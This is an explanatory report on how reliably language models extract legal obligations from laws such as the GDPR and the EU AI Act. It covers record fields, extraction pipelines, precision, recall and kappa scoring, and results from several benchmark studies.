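# How reliably language models extract obligations from statutes, regulations and executive orders

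## What an obligation record contains and how extraction is scored

Obligation extraction means reading a legal text and listing who must do what, under which conditions and by when. Lawyers and compliance staff have long done it by hand. Many now use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers a written instruction (the prompt). Most of the texts are statutes, regulations or executive orders. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, a regulation is a rule that an agency issues under powers a statute gives it. In the European Union, a regulation is a law that applies in every member state without further national legislation. One example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The closing words of its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016),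 make it "directly applicable in all Member States". An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies below them, often a long list of tasks with deadlines.

Companies want such lists because they have to comply. Governments want them partly to find out how much they already require. The EU has some 180,000 legal acts, and Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026) connect *EURO-5K*, their collection of labelled sentences from EU law, to the European Commission's target of cutting reporting burdens by 25%. Researchers use them too. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) argues for measuring the structure of regulation, where economists have mostly measured its volume. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) compares obligations in the proposed and final versions of 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency to see which public comments the agency acted on.

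### One sentence, field by field

Under the GDPR, a person (the "data subject") can ask the organisation that decides how to use their data (the "controller") for a copy of the data, or for its correction or erasure. Article 12(3), which *Rights of the data subject* by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces in full, requires the controller to report what it has done about a request within one month of receiving it. The controller may take two further months where the complexity and number of requests make that necessary. If it does, it "shall inform the data subject of any such extension", with reasons, within one month of receiving the request. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the EU institutions were still settling their negotiating positions on amendments to the GDPR.

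An obligation record for the duty to announce an extension looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assignee (who must act) | the controller |
| Action | tell the data subject that the answer will be late, and why |
| Beneficiary (who gains from it) | the data subject |
| Condition | the controller is extending the period for answering |
| Deadline | one month |
| Trigger date (when the clock starts) | the day the controller received the request |
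| Provision | GDPR Article 12(3), third sentence |

The sentence alone does not supply all of this. "Such extension" refers to the sentence before it, and only the paragraph's opening sentence specifies that "the request" means one under Articles 15 to 22. A hasty reader could easily start the month on the day the controller decides it needs more time, or record the two further months as the deadline. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?* clarifies that the controller must give notice before the initial month runs out and needs nobody's permission to extend. Even with a correct record, "one month from receipt" can yield different calendar dates in different countries because, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, national regulators do not all count the month the same way.

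There is no standard set of fields. Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in EU Regulation?*, use this duty as an example and split an obligation into its addressee (the assignee), predicate, target, specifications, pre-conditions and beneficiary. In this duty, the target is the information about the extension. They put time limits under "specifications", together with standards and methods, because they judged time constraints hard to model separately. Only the predicate is compulsory, since legal texts often leave the assignee implicit. Their prompt also makes the model label where each value came from: the sentence itself, the surrounding text, a cited provision, or the model's own background knowledge. A checker should look first at values labelled as background knowledge, because they are guesses.

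Other schemes record different fields. *Who Gets Heeded?* records an actor, a modal verb (such as "shall", "must" or "may"), an action and an object, so it has no obvious place for a deadline. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on US rulemaking, has the model copy the text verbatim and record its section number, actor, modal verb and type. It also has a "parent" field that links an exception to the obligation it limits. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) goes furthest with such links. It argues that legal meaning often depends on the relations between obligations, conditions and exceptions, and it has the model write the record as a small Python program that preserves them. A score on one scheme is therefore a poor guide to performance on another, because a model can do very well on a four-part record without being tested on deadlines.

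### Which statements count

OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), a technical standard for writing legal rules in machine-readable form, gives each rule the shape

$$\text{if } A_1, \dots, A_n \text{ then } C$$

where the $A_i$ are conditions and $C$ is the legal effect. What kind of statement it is depends on $C$. If $C$ is an act or state that the bearer must bring about, and failing to do so is a violation, the rule is an obligation. A prohibition reverses this, so that doing the act is the violation. Palmirani (2024), in *A LegalRuleML specialisation for reporting obligations*, writes the relation as

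$$\mathrm{PRO}(p) \equiv \mathrm{OBL}(\neg p)$$

That is, a ban on $p$ is an obligation to refrain from $p$, which is why prohibitions belong on a list of obligations.

Permissions are not obligations. Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a controller charge a reasonable fee for a manifestly unfounded request, or refuse it, and a controller that does neither has broken no rule. Rights are harder to classify. OASIS treats a right as a permission for one party that implies obligations or prohibitions on others. Article 17(1) gives the data subject a right to erasure and says the controller "shall have the obligation" to erase. Article 15(1) gives the data subject a right to obtain confirmation of whether their data is being processed, and to access it, but does not state the controller's matching duty. Whoever builds the list of obligations has to decide whether to include Article 15(1), and reasonable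 people could disagree.

Constitutive statements create a legal status or say what something counts as in law, and in Palmirani's account their conclusion can never contain a duty. They are easy to mistake for obligations because drafters also write them with "shall". Article 12(8) of the GDPR provides that the Commission "shall be empowered" to adopt certain further rules, which gives it a power it need not use. The GDPR also "shall be binding in its entirety", which assigns nobody a task. Definitions can use "shall" without imposing a duty too, as in the EU AI Act's provision that a reference to an economic operator "shall be understood as including" certain others. For this reason, Dal Pont and colleagues sort candidate sentences into six classes: definitions, constitutive statements, obligations, prohibitions, entitlements and authorisations. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes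 the sorting as legal analysis because it depends on whether a clause imposes a norm under law, which the wording alone may not settle.

Among true obligations, Dal Pont and colleagues separate duties to act from requirements that a thing be in some state. Telling the data subject about an extension is an act. The AI Act's demand that human oversight measures be "commensurate with the risks" describes a state. Because measures cannot have duties, someone has to work out from the rest of the law which party must make them commensurate. Palmirani distinguishes achievement obligations, which are met once the required thing has happened at least once in the period allowed, from maintenance obligations, which must hold at every moment. A compliance officer can tick the extension notice off a checklist, but a duty to maintain a record of data processing stays on it, and the deadline field in its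 row is correctly left empty.

Some projects extract only certain kinds of obligation. Koniaris and colleagues look for reporting obligations, meaning duties to submit information to a supervising authority, and exclude duties of conduct and duties to publish. They also exclude a sentence that says what an annual report "shall include", because the duty to submit the report is stated elsewhere. The extension notice in Article 12(3) would be a negative example under their definition because it goes to a private individual. Leaving it out would therefore be correct on their test but an error on Dal Pont and colleagues' test.

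### Ways of running a model over a legal text

The simplest method is to put the whole document in the prompt and ask for every obligation. *DOCKET* does this with a prompt that defines the unit to extract, fixes the output format, restricts the model to the part of the document that will become law, and then supplies the regulatory text. This gives the model every definition and cross-reference in the document, but a large legal code may not fit in the prompt, and the model must produce a very long list in one pass without skipping anything.

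The alternative is to cut the document into pieces and run the model on each. Dal Pont and colleagues split EU laws into paragraphs and keep only those that contain words such as "shall", "must", "should" or "has to". The model then processes the remaining sentences twice, first to sort them by type and then to fill in the fields. A sentence like the one on extensions is nearly useless on its own, so in the second pass the model also gets the whole article around each sentence and any provisions it cites. This approach lets the model focus on one piece at a time, but any provision the keyword filter discards is lost. For example, "No person may sell..." is a prohibition but contains none of those keywords.

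In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software splits the law into passages, ranks them by how well they match a question, and gives the top few to the model, which answers from those passages only. This works well for a question like "how long do we have to answer an access request?" It works much less well for compiling a complete list of obligations, because even a good model can't list an obligation from a passage that the search ranked too low.

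Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on sentences that people have labelled. *ComplianceNLP* (2026), a system for finding gaps in companies' compliance with financial rules, combines RAG with an extractor built this way. The extractor is LEGAL-BERT, a small model that labels text but cannot write it, fine-tuned on 8,742 sentences from American securities rules, EU investment law and the Basel III banking standards. The test sentences came from documents that were not used in training. Fine-tuning also builds in the labellers' definition of an obligation, so a model trained only on reporting obligations learns to ignore everything else. Few-shot prompting, which takes less work, puts a handful of labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

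### Precision, recall, F1 and agreement

Scoring compares the model's output with an answer key, a set of labels made by people. Suppose a lawyer reads 100 sentences of a statute and marks 50 as obligations. A model lists 45 sentences, and 40 of them are in the lawyer's 50. That gives 40 true positives (TP), 5 false positives (FP, wrongly listed), 10 false negatives (FN, missed) and 45 sentences that both left out.

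$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{40}{45} \approx 0.89 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{40}{50} = 0.80$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} = \frac{80}{95} \approx 0.84$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is closer to the lower one. A model that listed all 100 sentences as obligations would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of only 0.67. F1 also treats a missed duty and a spurious row as equally bad, and I doubt many compliance officers would agree. Accuracy, the share of all sentences handled correctly, is 0.85 here, but it is misleading when obligations are rare. If 5 sentences in 100 were obligations, a model that listed nothing would score 0.95.

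Precision also depends on how common obligations are in the test text. Koniaris and colleagues built their dataset with two negative sentences for every positive one, a reasonable mix for training. At that ratio, a model that catches 90% of obligations and wrongly flags 5% of other sentences has a precision of 0.90. In a legal code where one sentence in twenty imposes an obligation, the same model has a precision of 0.49, so about half of the sentences it flags impose no obligation.

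Scores depend on what counts as a match and on how obligations are divided into records. Finding the right sentence is easier than filling in the whole record. If a model got each of six fields right 95% of the time, independently, only about 74% of its records would be entirely right ($0.95^6$). The extension notice has two parts, the news of the delay and the reasons for it. *Who Gets Heeded?* splits compound obligations like this into separate records. If the key has two rows and the model returns one that covers both parts, a strict scorer will still record a miss.

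The key is itself the work of people who may disagree, so careful projects have two of them label the same sentences separately. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people guessing would often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of sentences on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "obligation". If a second lawyer replaced the model in the example above and the counts stayed the same, the two lawyers would agree on 85 of 100 sentences, so $p_o = 0.85$. One would say "obligation" 50% of the time and the other 45%, so $p_e = 0.50 \times 0.45 + 0.50 \times 0.55 = 0.50$, and $\kappa = 0.35/0.50 = 0.70$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

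### Why missed obligations go unseen

A checker can find and remove a wrongly listed obligation by looking up the provision number in its row and reading the sentence in the law. In the worked example, that takes 45 short checks. A missed obligation has no row, so to find it someone has to read the text the model left out, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

Research designs show the same imbalance. *Who Gets Heeded?* audits the precision of its extraction on 66 obligations from one fuel regulation and leaves recall out of scope. Dal Pont and colleagues had legal experts judge random samples of 30 sentences per regulation, and they acknowledge that this design does not account for false positives or false negatives. Neither choice is unreasonable, because measuring recall requires an answer key made by reading the entire text, which is a lot of work.

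Reading a random sample of the rejected sentences takes less work, but it is a weak check when misses are rare. If one rejected sentence in 200 contains an obligation, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has about a 61% chance of finding none ($0.995^{100}$). At that rate, a code with 20,000 rejected sentences would have 100 missed obligations.

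## Deciding which sentences impose an obligation

Extracting obligations starts with deciding whether each sentence imposes one, and the simplest method is to search for the words drafters use to command something. RegData, a data set by Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin, counts each "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required" in the Code of Federal Regulations, the compiled rules of US agencies, as one restriction. *Who Gets Heeded?* treats RegData as the baseline for measuring regulation. Coglianese and colleagues object that the count ignores waivers and exemptions and mixes duties on the agency with duties on the people it regulates.

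A count like that may still be good enough for comparing the amount of regulation in different years. But a compliance list needs the right sentences, and a sentence can contain these words without imposing an obligation, or impose one without using them. "Shall" also appears in definitions and grants of power. It can even create a right, as in a lease under which the tenant "shall be entitled to" something but doesn't have to take it.

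Many duties contain none of these words. *DOCKET* gives two examples from proposed rules. One prohibits public use of a stretch of the Eagle River in Alaska without a modal verb, providing that the area "is permanently closed for public use at all times". The other, a fishing rule, limits the catch per commercial trip with the words "Gray triggerfish—25 fish", which include no verb.

*Who Gets Heeded?* gives a rough idea of how much a word search misses. It first extracts obligations with a parser, a program that works out the grammar of each sentence, and relies on a fixed list of modal verbs to find them. In one proposed EPA rule, the parser found 569 obligations. A further pass over whole sections, with GPT-5 verifying the results, added 278, typically passive constructions and duties stated inside definitions. If those 278 are right, the parser caught at most 67% of the rule's obligations.

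### EURO-5K: reporting obligations in EU law

Most of the careful measurement concerns the duty to report to an authority. Piskorski and Skotarczak (2025), of the EU Publications Office, define the task as finding the passages of EU law that introduce an obligation to provide information, along with the parties and the timing. With the *EURO-5K* data set, a model only has to find the sentence that introduces the obligation. Koniaris and colleagues labelled its 5,253 sentences, which come from 136 EU acts, and their labelling method affects how the scores should be read.

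Koniaris and colleagues started from an older collection of 187,829 sentences, in which legal experts at the Commission's Joint Research Centre had marked 30,432 passages as reporting requirements. Many of these passages were unsuitable for training. Some were form labels or section headings, about 35% ran over several sentences, and others stated duties of conduct or duties to publish. The researchers filtered the passages by reporting verbs and modal verbs, split the long ones into sentences, and had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judge them against five criteria. A sentence had to meet the definition of a reporting obligation given earlier, contain a reporting action such as "submit" or "notify", and use mandatory language.

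They then trained a small model on the labels so far, used it to search the rejected sentences for obligations they had missed, and put the sentences it found through the same review. They did this three times. The result is 1,751 reporting obligations and 3,502 other sentences, including 532 "hard negatives" that resemble reporting obligations but are not.

As a check, two people independently labelled 200 of the sentences. They agreed on 80.3% (kappa 0.613). One of them agreed more often with the automated labels (90.0%, kappa 0.804) than with the other person. The automated labels therefore partly reflect how Claude Sonnet 4 interprets the five criteria. A model that scored 0.95 against them might interpret the law better than its rivals, or only more like Claude does.

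For the test, Koniaris and colleagues used 788 sentences (263 obligations and 525 others) from acts they had kept out of the training data.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword pattern | 0.909 | 0.228 | 0.365 |
| Grammar rules (dependency parsing) | 0.710 | 0.745 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, few-shot prompt | 0.642 | 0.935 | 0.762 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.867 | 0.916 | 0.891 |
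| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.858 | 0.875 | 0.866 |
| Saul-7B (Mistral with extra legal training), fine-tuned | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.869 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.818 | 0.920 | 0.865 |
| Legal-BERT, fine-tuned | 0.850 | 0.921 | 0.883 |

The keyword pattern combined a word like "shall" with a reporting verb. Of its 66 matches, 60 were correct, but it missed 203 obligations, probably because it was too rigid about phrasing. For example, the data set counts "Notifications shall be made within three working days" as the start of a reporting obligation, but a search for "shall notify" would miss it. Missing modal verbs can't explain most of the misses, because the labelling criteria require mandatory wording.

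Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, did nearly the opposite when given only instructions and five examples. It missed 17 obligations and wrongly flagged 137 of the 525 other sentences. Koniaris and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single prompt without tuning it, so the score may understate what prompting can do. They also drew the five examples at random, and one of the two negative examples seems to be a poor one. It states that a competent authority's decision "shall be immediately notified to:" but is cut off before the list of recipients, which determines whether this is a reporting obligation.

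Fine-tuning the same model cut false alarms from 137 to 37, while misses rose from 17 to 22. The much smaller BERT models came close, and they may even be better if the task is only to find the right sentence. BERT-base wrongly flagged 24 sentences and missed 19, for an F1 of about 0.92. Its lower score in the table probably reflects a stricter test that also penalises a passage with the wrong start or end. Extra legal training made no significant difference to the final scores, and all the models gained little from more data after about 3,000 sentences. For a type of obligation defined this narrowly, a small model trained on a few thousand labelled examples can work well.

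Koniaris and colleagues tested no frontier models. The only large model they used was Claude Sonnet 4, which did labelling and was not scored on the test set. After the keyword filtering, its labels matched each human's about as well as the humans' labels matched each other, or better. This is weak evidence that a larger model can do this job roughly as well as a trained person, and it is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

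The ranking in the table also did not hold on another dataset. Koniaris and colleagues ran the fine-tuned models on 257 financial reporting obligations collected by others. Llama, which ranks first in the table, found 68% of them, while Saul-7B found 90% and a lightly fine-tuned BERT-base found 89%. Most of BERT-base's 29 misses were sentences that the *EURO-5K* definition deliberately excludes, such as the Commission informing member states of measures it has taken. Llama missed 83, including at least 54 that BERT-base found.

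### What happens when obligations are rare

One sentence in three in the *EURO-5K* test is a reporting obligation, far more than in a real body of law, so the drop in precision described earlier applies here. If $p$ is the share of sentences that are obligations, $r$ is the model's recall and $f$ is the share of other sentences that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

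In the test, the few-shot model had $r = 246/263 = 0.935$ and $f = 137/525 = 0.261$. The fine-tuned model had $r = 241/263 = 0.916$ and $f = 37/525 = 0.070$.

If 500 of 10,000 sentences (5%) are reporting obligations and the models have the same recall and false-positive rates as before, the few-shot model finds 468 of the obligations and wrongly flags about 2,479 of the other 9,500 sentences. Its precision is $468/2{,}947$, or about 16%. The fine-tuned model finds 458 and wrongly flags about 670, for a precision of $458/1{,}128$, or about 41%.

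| Share of sentences that are reporting obligations | Precision, few-shot | Precision, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (the test set) | 64% | 87% |
| 16% | 41% | 71% |
| 5% | 16% | 41% |
| 1% | 3% | 12% |

The true share of sentences in EU law that impose reporting obligations is uncertain. The experts originally made about 16 marks for every 100 sentences, but many of those were not reporting obligations. The 1,751 kept after curation come to about 1%, but curation may have dropped some real ones, so 5% is a guess between the two. The problem is milder for someone who wants obligations of every kind, since duties of conduct are far more common than duties to report.

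The 41% is probably too pessimistic. The calculation assumes that the model makes mistakes as often on ordinary legal text as on the test set, which includes hard negatives by design. Koniaris and colleagues also ran their fine-tuned models over 1,451 sentences from a separate sample of EU legislation spanning five decades. Llama flagged 87 of them. The researchers checked 25 of those by hand, and 23 (92%) were real reporting obligations. If that rate held for all 87, reporting obligations made up at least about 5% of the sample, as in the worked example. Twenty-five sentences is not many, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about 75%, still far above 41%. Other models did worse, with Legal-BERT and Saul-7B at 76%.

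Nobody ran the few-shot model on that sample, so its 16% precision has not been checked there. A model with low precision can still be useful. Someone who reads only the 2,947 sentences it flags, instead of all 10,000, reads about 70% less and misses 32 of the 500 obligations. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed report would do.

### Confusing "may" with "shall"

A sentence can contain a rule without imposing a duty, and "may" causes the most trouble here. It can grant permission, as in "students may reside off-campus", describe something that might happen, or, when followed by "not", forbid something.

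*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) tested this on the policy documents of the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand. These are not statutes, but they use much of the same language. The model was Mistral 7B, another small open model, without fine-tuning. It correctly labelled 290 of the 308 obligations and 46 of the 60 prohibitions, but only 49 of the 75 permissions (65.3%), and it labelled 22 permissions as obligations. For example, the documents allow students to live off campus from their second semester, and this kind of error would turn that permission into a requirement.

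People misread "may" too. When Kaewsawee and colleagues audited their answer key, they found 12 sentences wrongly marked as permissions. In ten, "may" was part of an obligation, and the other two said "may not", which is a prohibition. They also built a filter to remove uses of "may" that grant no permission. Without it, the pipeline admitted 56 more candidate rules, most of them apparently spurious.

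The errors get much worse when the drafting style changes. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, Mistral's F1 fell to 0.038 on permissions and 0.569 on obligations. Kaewsawee and colleagues trace this to the lease phrase "shall be entitled to", where the word "shall" led the model to classify a tenant's right as an obligation. A simple classifier based on word counts, trained on the university's rules, beat Mistral on those rules (90.3% accuracy against 86.9%). On the leases the two were about equally poor, even though the classifier had trained on lease clauses. A good score on one type of document is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on another.

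A bigger model would probably only partly avoid this, judging by the GPT-5 audit in *Who Gets Heeded?*. In that audit, the parser proposes candidates, including sentences with permissive verbs such as "may" and "authorized to", and GPT-5 verifies each one. The two authors each graded 66 extracted obligations from a single rule, the Renewable Fuel Standard, which sets how much renewable fuel must go into the US supply. They gave identical grades on all 66, rating 53 good, 10 borderline and 3 bad. Precision is 95% (confidence interval 88% to 98%) if the borderline cases count as correct and 80% if they count as wrong.

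All three bad extractions came from sentences of the form "EPA may publish...", which GPT-5 classified as obligations on the companies that the rule regulates. This is wrong because "may" leaves the choice open and because the choice belongs to the agency. Coglianese and colleagues found the same fault in counting words, and GPT-5 still made the error despite being much more capable than that method.

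The 95% figure may be too high, because the authors used this same rule while developing the pipeline. Their perfect agreement probably also reflects an easier task than the one in *EURO-5K*. They judged existing extractions, while the *EURO-5K* annotators had to decide about raw sentences, many of them borderline. Nobody measured how many obligations GPT-5 missed.

### GPT-5 on every clause of two laws

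*From Regulation to Requirements* does measure misses, but on a slightly different question. It splits the GDPR into 398 clauses and the AI Act into 574, each a numbered paragraph with its lettered points, and asks GPT-5 separately whether each clause is "requirement-bearing", meaning that it implies something a software system must do for its owner to comply. A duty to appoint a data protection officer binds a company but may imply nothing about its software, so it may not count. A clause that grants a right, like the right to erasure, does count because a system has to implement it.

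GPT-5's headline F1 scores are 0.815 for the GDPR and 0.779 for the AI Act. These are macro-averages, which give equal weight to the F1 for requirement-bearing clauses and the F1 for all other clauses. They don't show that nearly all of GPT-5's errors were false positives, which can be worked out from the other published figures. An accuracy of 0.832 on 398 GDPR clauses means 67 errors. Of these, 61 were false positives, so GPT-5 missed only 6 of about 112 requirement-bearing clauses. On the AI Act, an accuracy of 0.803 means 113 errors, and the paper reports 113 false positives, so GPT-5 missed none of about 135 requirement-bearing clauses.

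| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 398 | 574 |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.815 | 0.779 |
| Wrongly flagged | 61 | 113 |
| Missed (derived) | 6 | 0 |
| Precision on flagged clauses (derived) | about 0.63 | about 0.54 |

Almost all of GPT-5's errors were sentences it wrongly counted as obligations, and most compliance officers would prefer that to missing real ones. Its recall is also much better than a reader would expect from the F1 scores.

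Some of the false positives are arguable. GPT-5 flagged Article 1(3) of the GDPR, which forbids restricting or banning the flow of personal data inside the EU, as a constraint on data transfers. The annotators considered it a principle addressed to legislators. They were six requirements engineers without legal training, so a lawyer might sometimes have agreed with the model instead. Only one annotator labelled each clause, except for 50 shared clauses, on which agreement was high (0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa).

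The prompt helped by warning GPT-5 about three kinds of clause that are easy to misclassify: those that grant rights or permissions, those that state exceptions, and those with no modal verb. It also required a one-sentence reason for each answer. Prompts that asked only for a label gave inconsistent results on the same kinds of clause.

The paper also tests whether the yes-or-no step needs to be separate. In an alternative version, GPT-5 received every clause and had to write software requirements only where the clause implied some. GPT-5.4, a later model that served as judge, rated the correctness of the GDPR requirements at 2.81 out of 5 in that version, against 3.81 with the separate filter. The drop was similar for the AI Act. GPT-5 did both tasks less well when it had to decide and write in one step, which is a practical argument for making the decision separately, even with a strong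 model.

### 676,000 provisions, and what people checked

*DOCKET* shows that extraction is now affordable at large scale. It used gpt-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, to process 17,198 proposed and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies. The model extracted 301,892 provisions from the proposed rules and 374,026 from the final ones for $67.60 in total, or about $1 per 10,000 provisions. Not all of these are obligations, because the prompt also asked for permissions, conditions and exceptions.

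The cost includes a repair, because the first attempt returned empty answers for about 23,000 documents, more than half of the total. An empty answer is correct for a document that changes no regulatory text, so a failed run looks just like a correct one. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, 7 of the 36 rulemakings yielded no verified obligations in their proposed versions. Anyone running such a pipeline should read a few of the documents for which it returns nothing.

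*DOCKET* reports that people validated eleven steps of its pipeline and found 95% of the model's labels correct, but those steps do not include provision extraction. They come after it and include matching comments to provisions, pairing proposed provisions with final ones, and classifying commenters and agency responses. The main text gives 50 labels per step, but the counts in the appendix are ten or fewer. One person checked the labels, could see the model's answers while doing so, and agreed with the model on 97 of the 102 cases they could decide. In a separate comparison, also of matching, Claude Sonnet agreed with gpt-5-mini on 92.9% of 1,000 pairs.

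The 676,000 provisions therefore have no published precision or recall. All ten proposed-to-final pairings in the hand check were correct, which suggests that the extracted text is at least recognisable as provisions. People who had not seen the model's output could label a few hundred sentences drawn at random from the rules themselves, which would give a first estimate of precision and recall.

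## Identifying who must act

A compliance officer usually filters a list of obligations by assignee, the party that must act, and reads only the rows for their own organisation. If a model fills in the wrong assignee, the obligation will be missing from the list of the organisation that must meet it and will appear on another's. The assignee is often easy to identify. In "Deployers shall assign human oversight to natural persons", from *Article 26* of the AI Act, it is the subject of the sentence. (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system.) The assignee is harder to identify when it is implicit, meaning that the sentence does not name it.

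### How a text leaves the assignee out

Passive verbs are the most familiar reason a legal text leaves unclear who must act. Article 61(2) of the AI Act, which covers people who take part in tests of AI systems, provides that "the informed consent shall be dated and documented" and that participants get a copy, without mentioning who must do this. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) contrasts "You must submit the report" with "Taxes must be paid" and explains that formal logics of obligation have difficulty distinguishing the two kinds.

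Some passive sentences do name the actor, after the word "by". The extractor in *Extracting Formal Models from Normative Texts* (2017) used grammar rules to turn those sentences into active ones. Programs can still misread them. *Computational Identification of Regulatory Statements in EU Legislation* (2025) gives the example of an aviation rule under which "the privileges of the holder shall be limited by the competent authority". The parser identified "the competent authority" as the actor, did not find that phrase in ConceptNet, the vocabulary database it relied on, and classified the sentence as non-regulatory. The paper says the parser should have picked "the holder". The rule does affect the holder, but the assignee in an obligation record is the authority, because it has to do the limiting.

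In contracts too, the party a sentence affects may differ from the party it obliges. *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (2022) presents a data set of lease sentences labelled from one party's point of view at a time. It labels "Rent shall be payable at Lessor's place of business" as an entitlement of the lessor, but the sentence also obliges the tenant to pay, without mentioning the tenant.

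Other provisions put the requirement on a thing rather than a party. In the July 2026 consolidated text of the AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the first paragraph begins "High-risk AI systems shall be designed and developed in such a way" that people can oversee them. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) separates "agentive" obligations, which hold only for a particular type of party, from general ones. Its example of an agentive obligation is the provider's duty to have a quality management system. Anyone who wants a usable list of obligations has to assign each general requirement to a type of party.

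A pronoun can also stand in for the assignee. Article 68(4) of the Act includes the sentence "They shall neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", where "they" are the experts on the Act's scientific panel, named in the preceding sentence. Lists cause a similar problem when software splits a law into pieces. *Article 16* on artificialintelligenceact.eu opens with "Providers of high-risk AI systems shall:", followed by twelve lettered points, including "keep the documentation referred to in Article 18". If the software splits the article at the letters, that point loses both the provider and the word "shall", so a keyword filter would probably discard it before a model tried to identify the assignee.

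Sometimes the sentence names a party, but a definition elsewhere changes who that party is. Under the AI Act's definitions, a "national competent authority" is either a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that check AI systems for conformity, or a market surveillance authority. For systems used by EU institutions, it means the European Data Protection Supervisor, which can therefore have duties under provisions that never mention it. Similarly, "provider" includes a company that commissions an AI system from a contractor and sells it under its own brand, even if its staff wrote none of the code.

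Finally, several parties may share a duty, or one may delegate the work to another. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes both arrangements under the GDPR. If company Y surveys company X's customers on X's instructions, X is the controller and Y is the processor. Two organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data are joint controllers and share responsibility. A processor may hire a subcontractor with the controller's consent, but remains fully liable to the controller if the subcontractor fails to meet its obligations. A record that allows only one assignee would omit a joint controller, and one that names only the subcontractor would omit the processor, which remains liable.

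### The Bologna pipeline

Dal Pont and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bologna, ran the most detailed published test of the assignee field and presented it in June 2025 at ICAIL, an academic conference on AI and law. They ran one pipeline over the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its first three modules follow the steps described earlier. A keyword filter removes some sentences, the model sorts the rest by type, and the model then fills in the fields of each obligation. The model also writes a short justification for each choice of type, and it can list more than one assignee. A fourth module puts the results into a knowledge graph, in which the parties are nodes and the obligations are the links between them.

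The fourth module groups extracted assignees that are worded differently. Legal experts chose general concepts such as "provider", and software grouped variants like "providers of AI system" and "prospective provider" under them. A user can then search for everything a provider must do. But the same cluster includes "providers of high-risk AI system", so a company whose system is not high-risk would see duties that don't apply to it.

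The model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in December 2024. It was not among the strongest models even when the paper appeared. The researchers did not fine-tune it because of the cost of labelling data, and instead used long prompts with a few worked examples.

The model also gave each value one of the source labels described earlier ("stated", "context", "citation" or "background knowledge"), or "none" where it had no reliable answer. In early trials, asking for the label seemed to reduce invented values, although the paper gives no figures.

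A later paper by the same group prints the model's output for the informed-consent sentence in Article 61(2). Llama gave the assignee as "the provider or its legal representative" and labelled it background knowledge. The only legal representative in that sentence is the test participant's, so a checker would have to read more of the Act to find out whether "its legal representative" is right. The label was still useful because it marked the entry as one to check. In the second module, the same model had described the assignee only as whoever is "responsible for obtaining informed consent", which is vaguer and harder to get wrong.

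### What the accuracy figures rest on

Four legal experts who had not worked on the system reviewed a random sample of 30 sentences from each law. Two of them judged each sentence independently. The model got credit for an element only if both marked it correct, so any disagreement counted as a mistake by the model.

Some sentences contain more than one obligation, and the published percentages are consistent with 35 records for the AI Act, 38 for the DSA and 31 for the GDPR. These counts can be used to calculate how often the experts disagreed about the assignee.

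| | AI Act | DSA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignee accuracy (published) | above 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Records reviewed (derived) | 35 | 38 | 31 |
| Both experts accepted the assignee (derived) | 35 | 36 | 23 |
| Experts disagreed (derived) | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Both experts rejected it (derived) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 95% confidence interval for accuracy | 0.90–1.00 | 0.83–0.99 | 0.57–0.86 |
| Source label accuracy (published) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

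Across all three laws, the experts jointly rejected one assignee out of 104. The 0.74 for the GDPR mostly reflects seven records on which one lawyer accepted the answer and the other did not. Had a third expert settled those seven, the score could have been anywhere between 0.74 and 0.97. The score is therefore a poor measure of how often Llama was wrong. It better reflects how often two lawyers disagree about whether the party named is the right one, and that disagreement makes it harder to build an answer key.

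The gap between the laws is probably not just noise from small samples, because the intervals for the AI Act and the GDPR do not overlap. Dal Pont and colleagues had expected the AI Act to be the harder text. They attribute its better score to their prompts, which they wrote for that law and filled with examples modelled on it. If they are right, the DSA and GDPR scores are a better guide than the AI Act's 0.99 to performance on laws the prompts were not written for. The GDPR might also be less clear about who must act. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it did not test prompts written for the GDPR.

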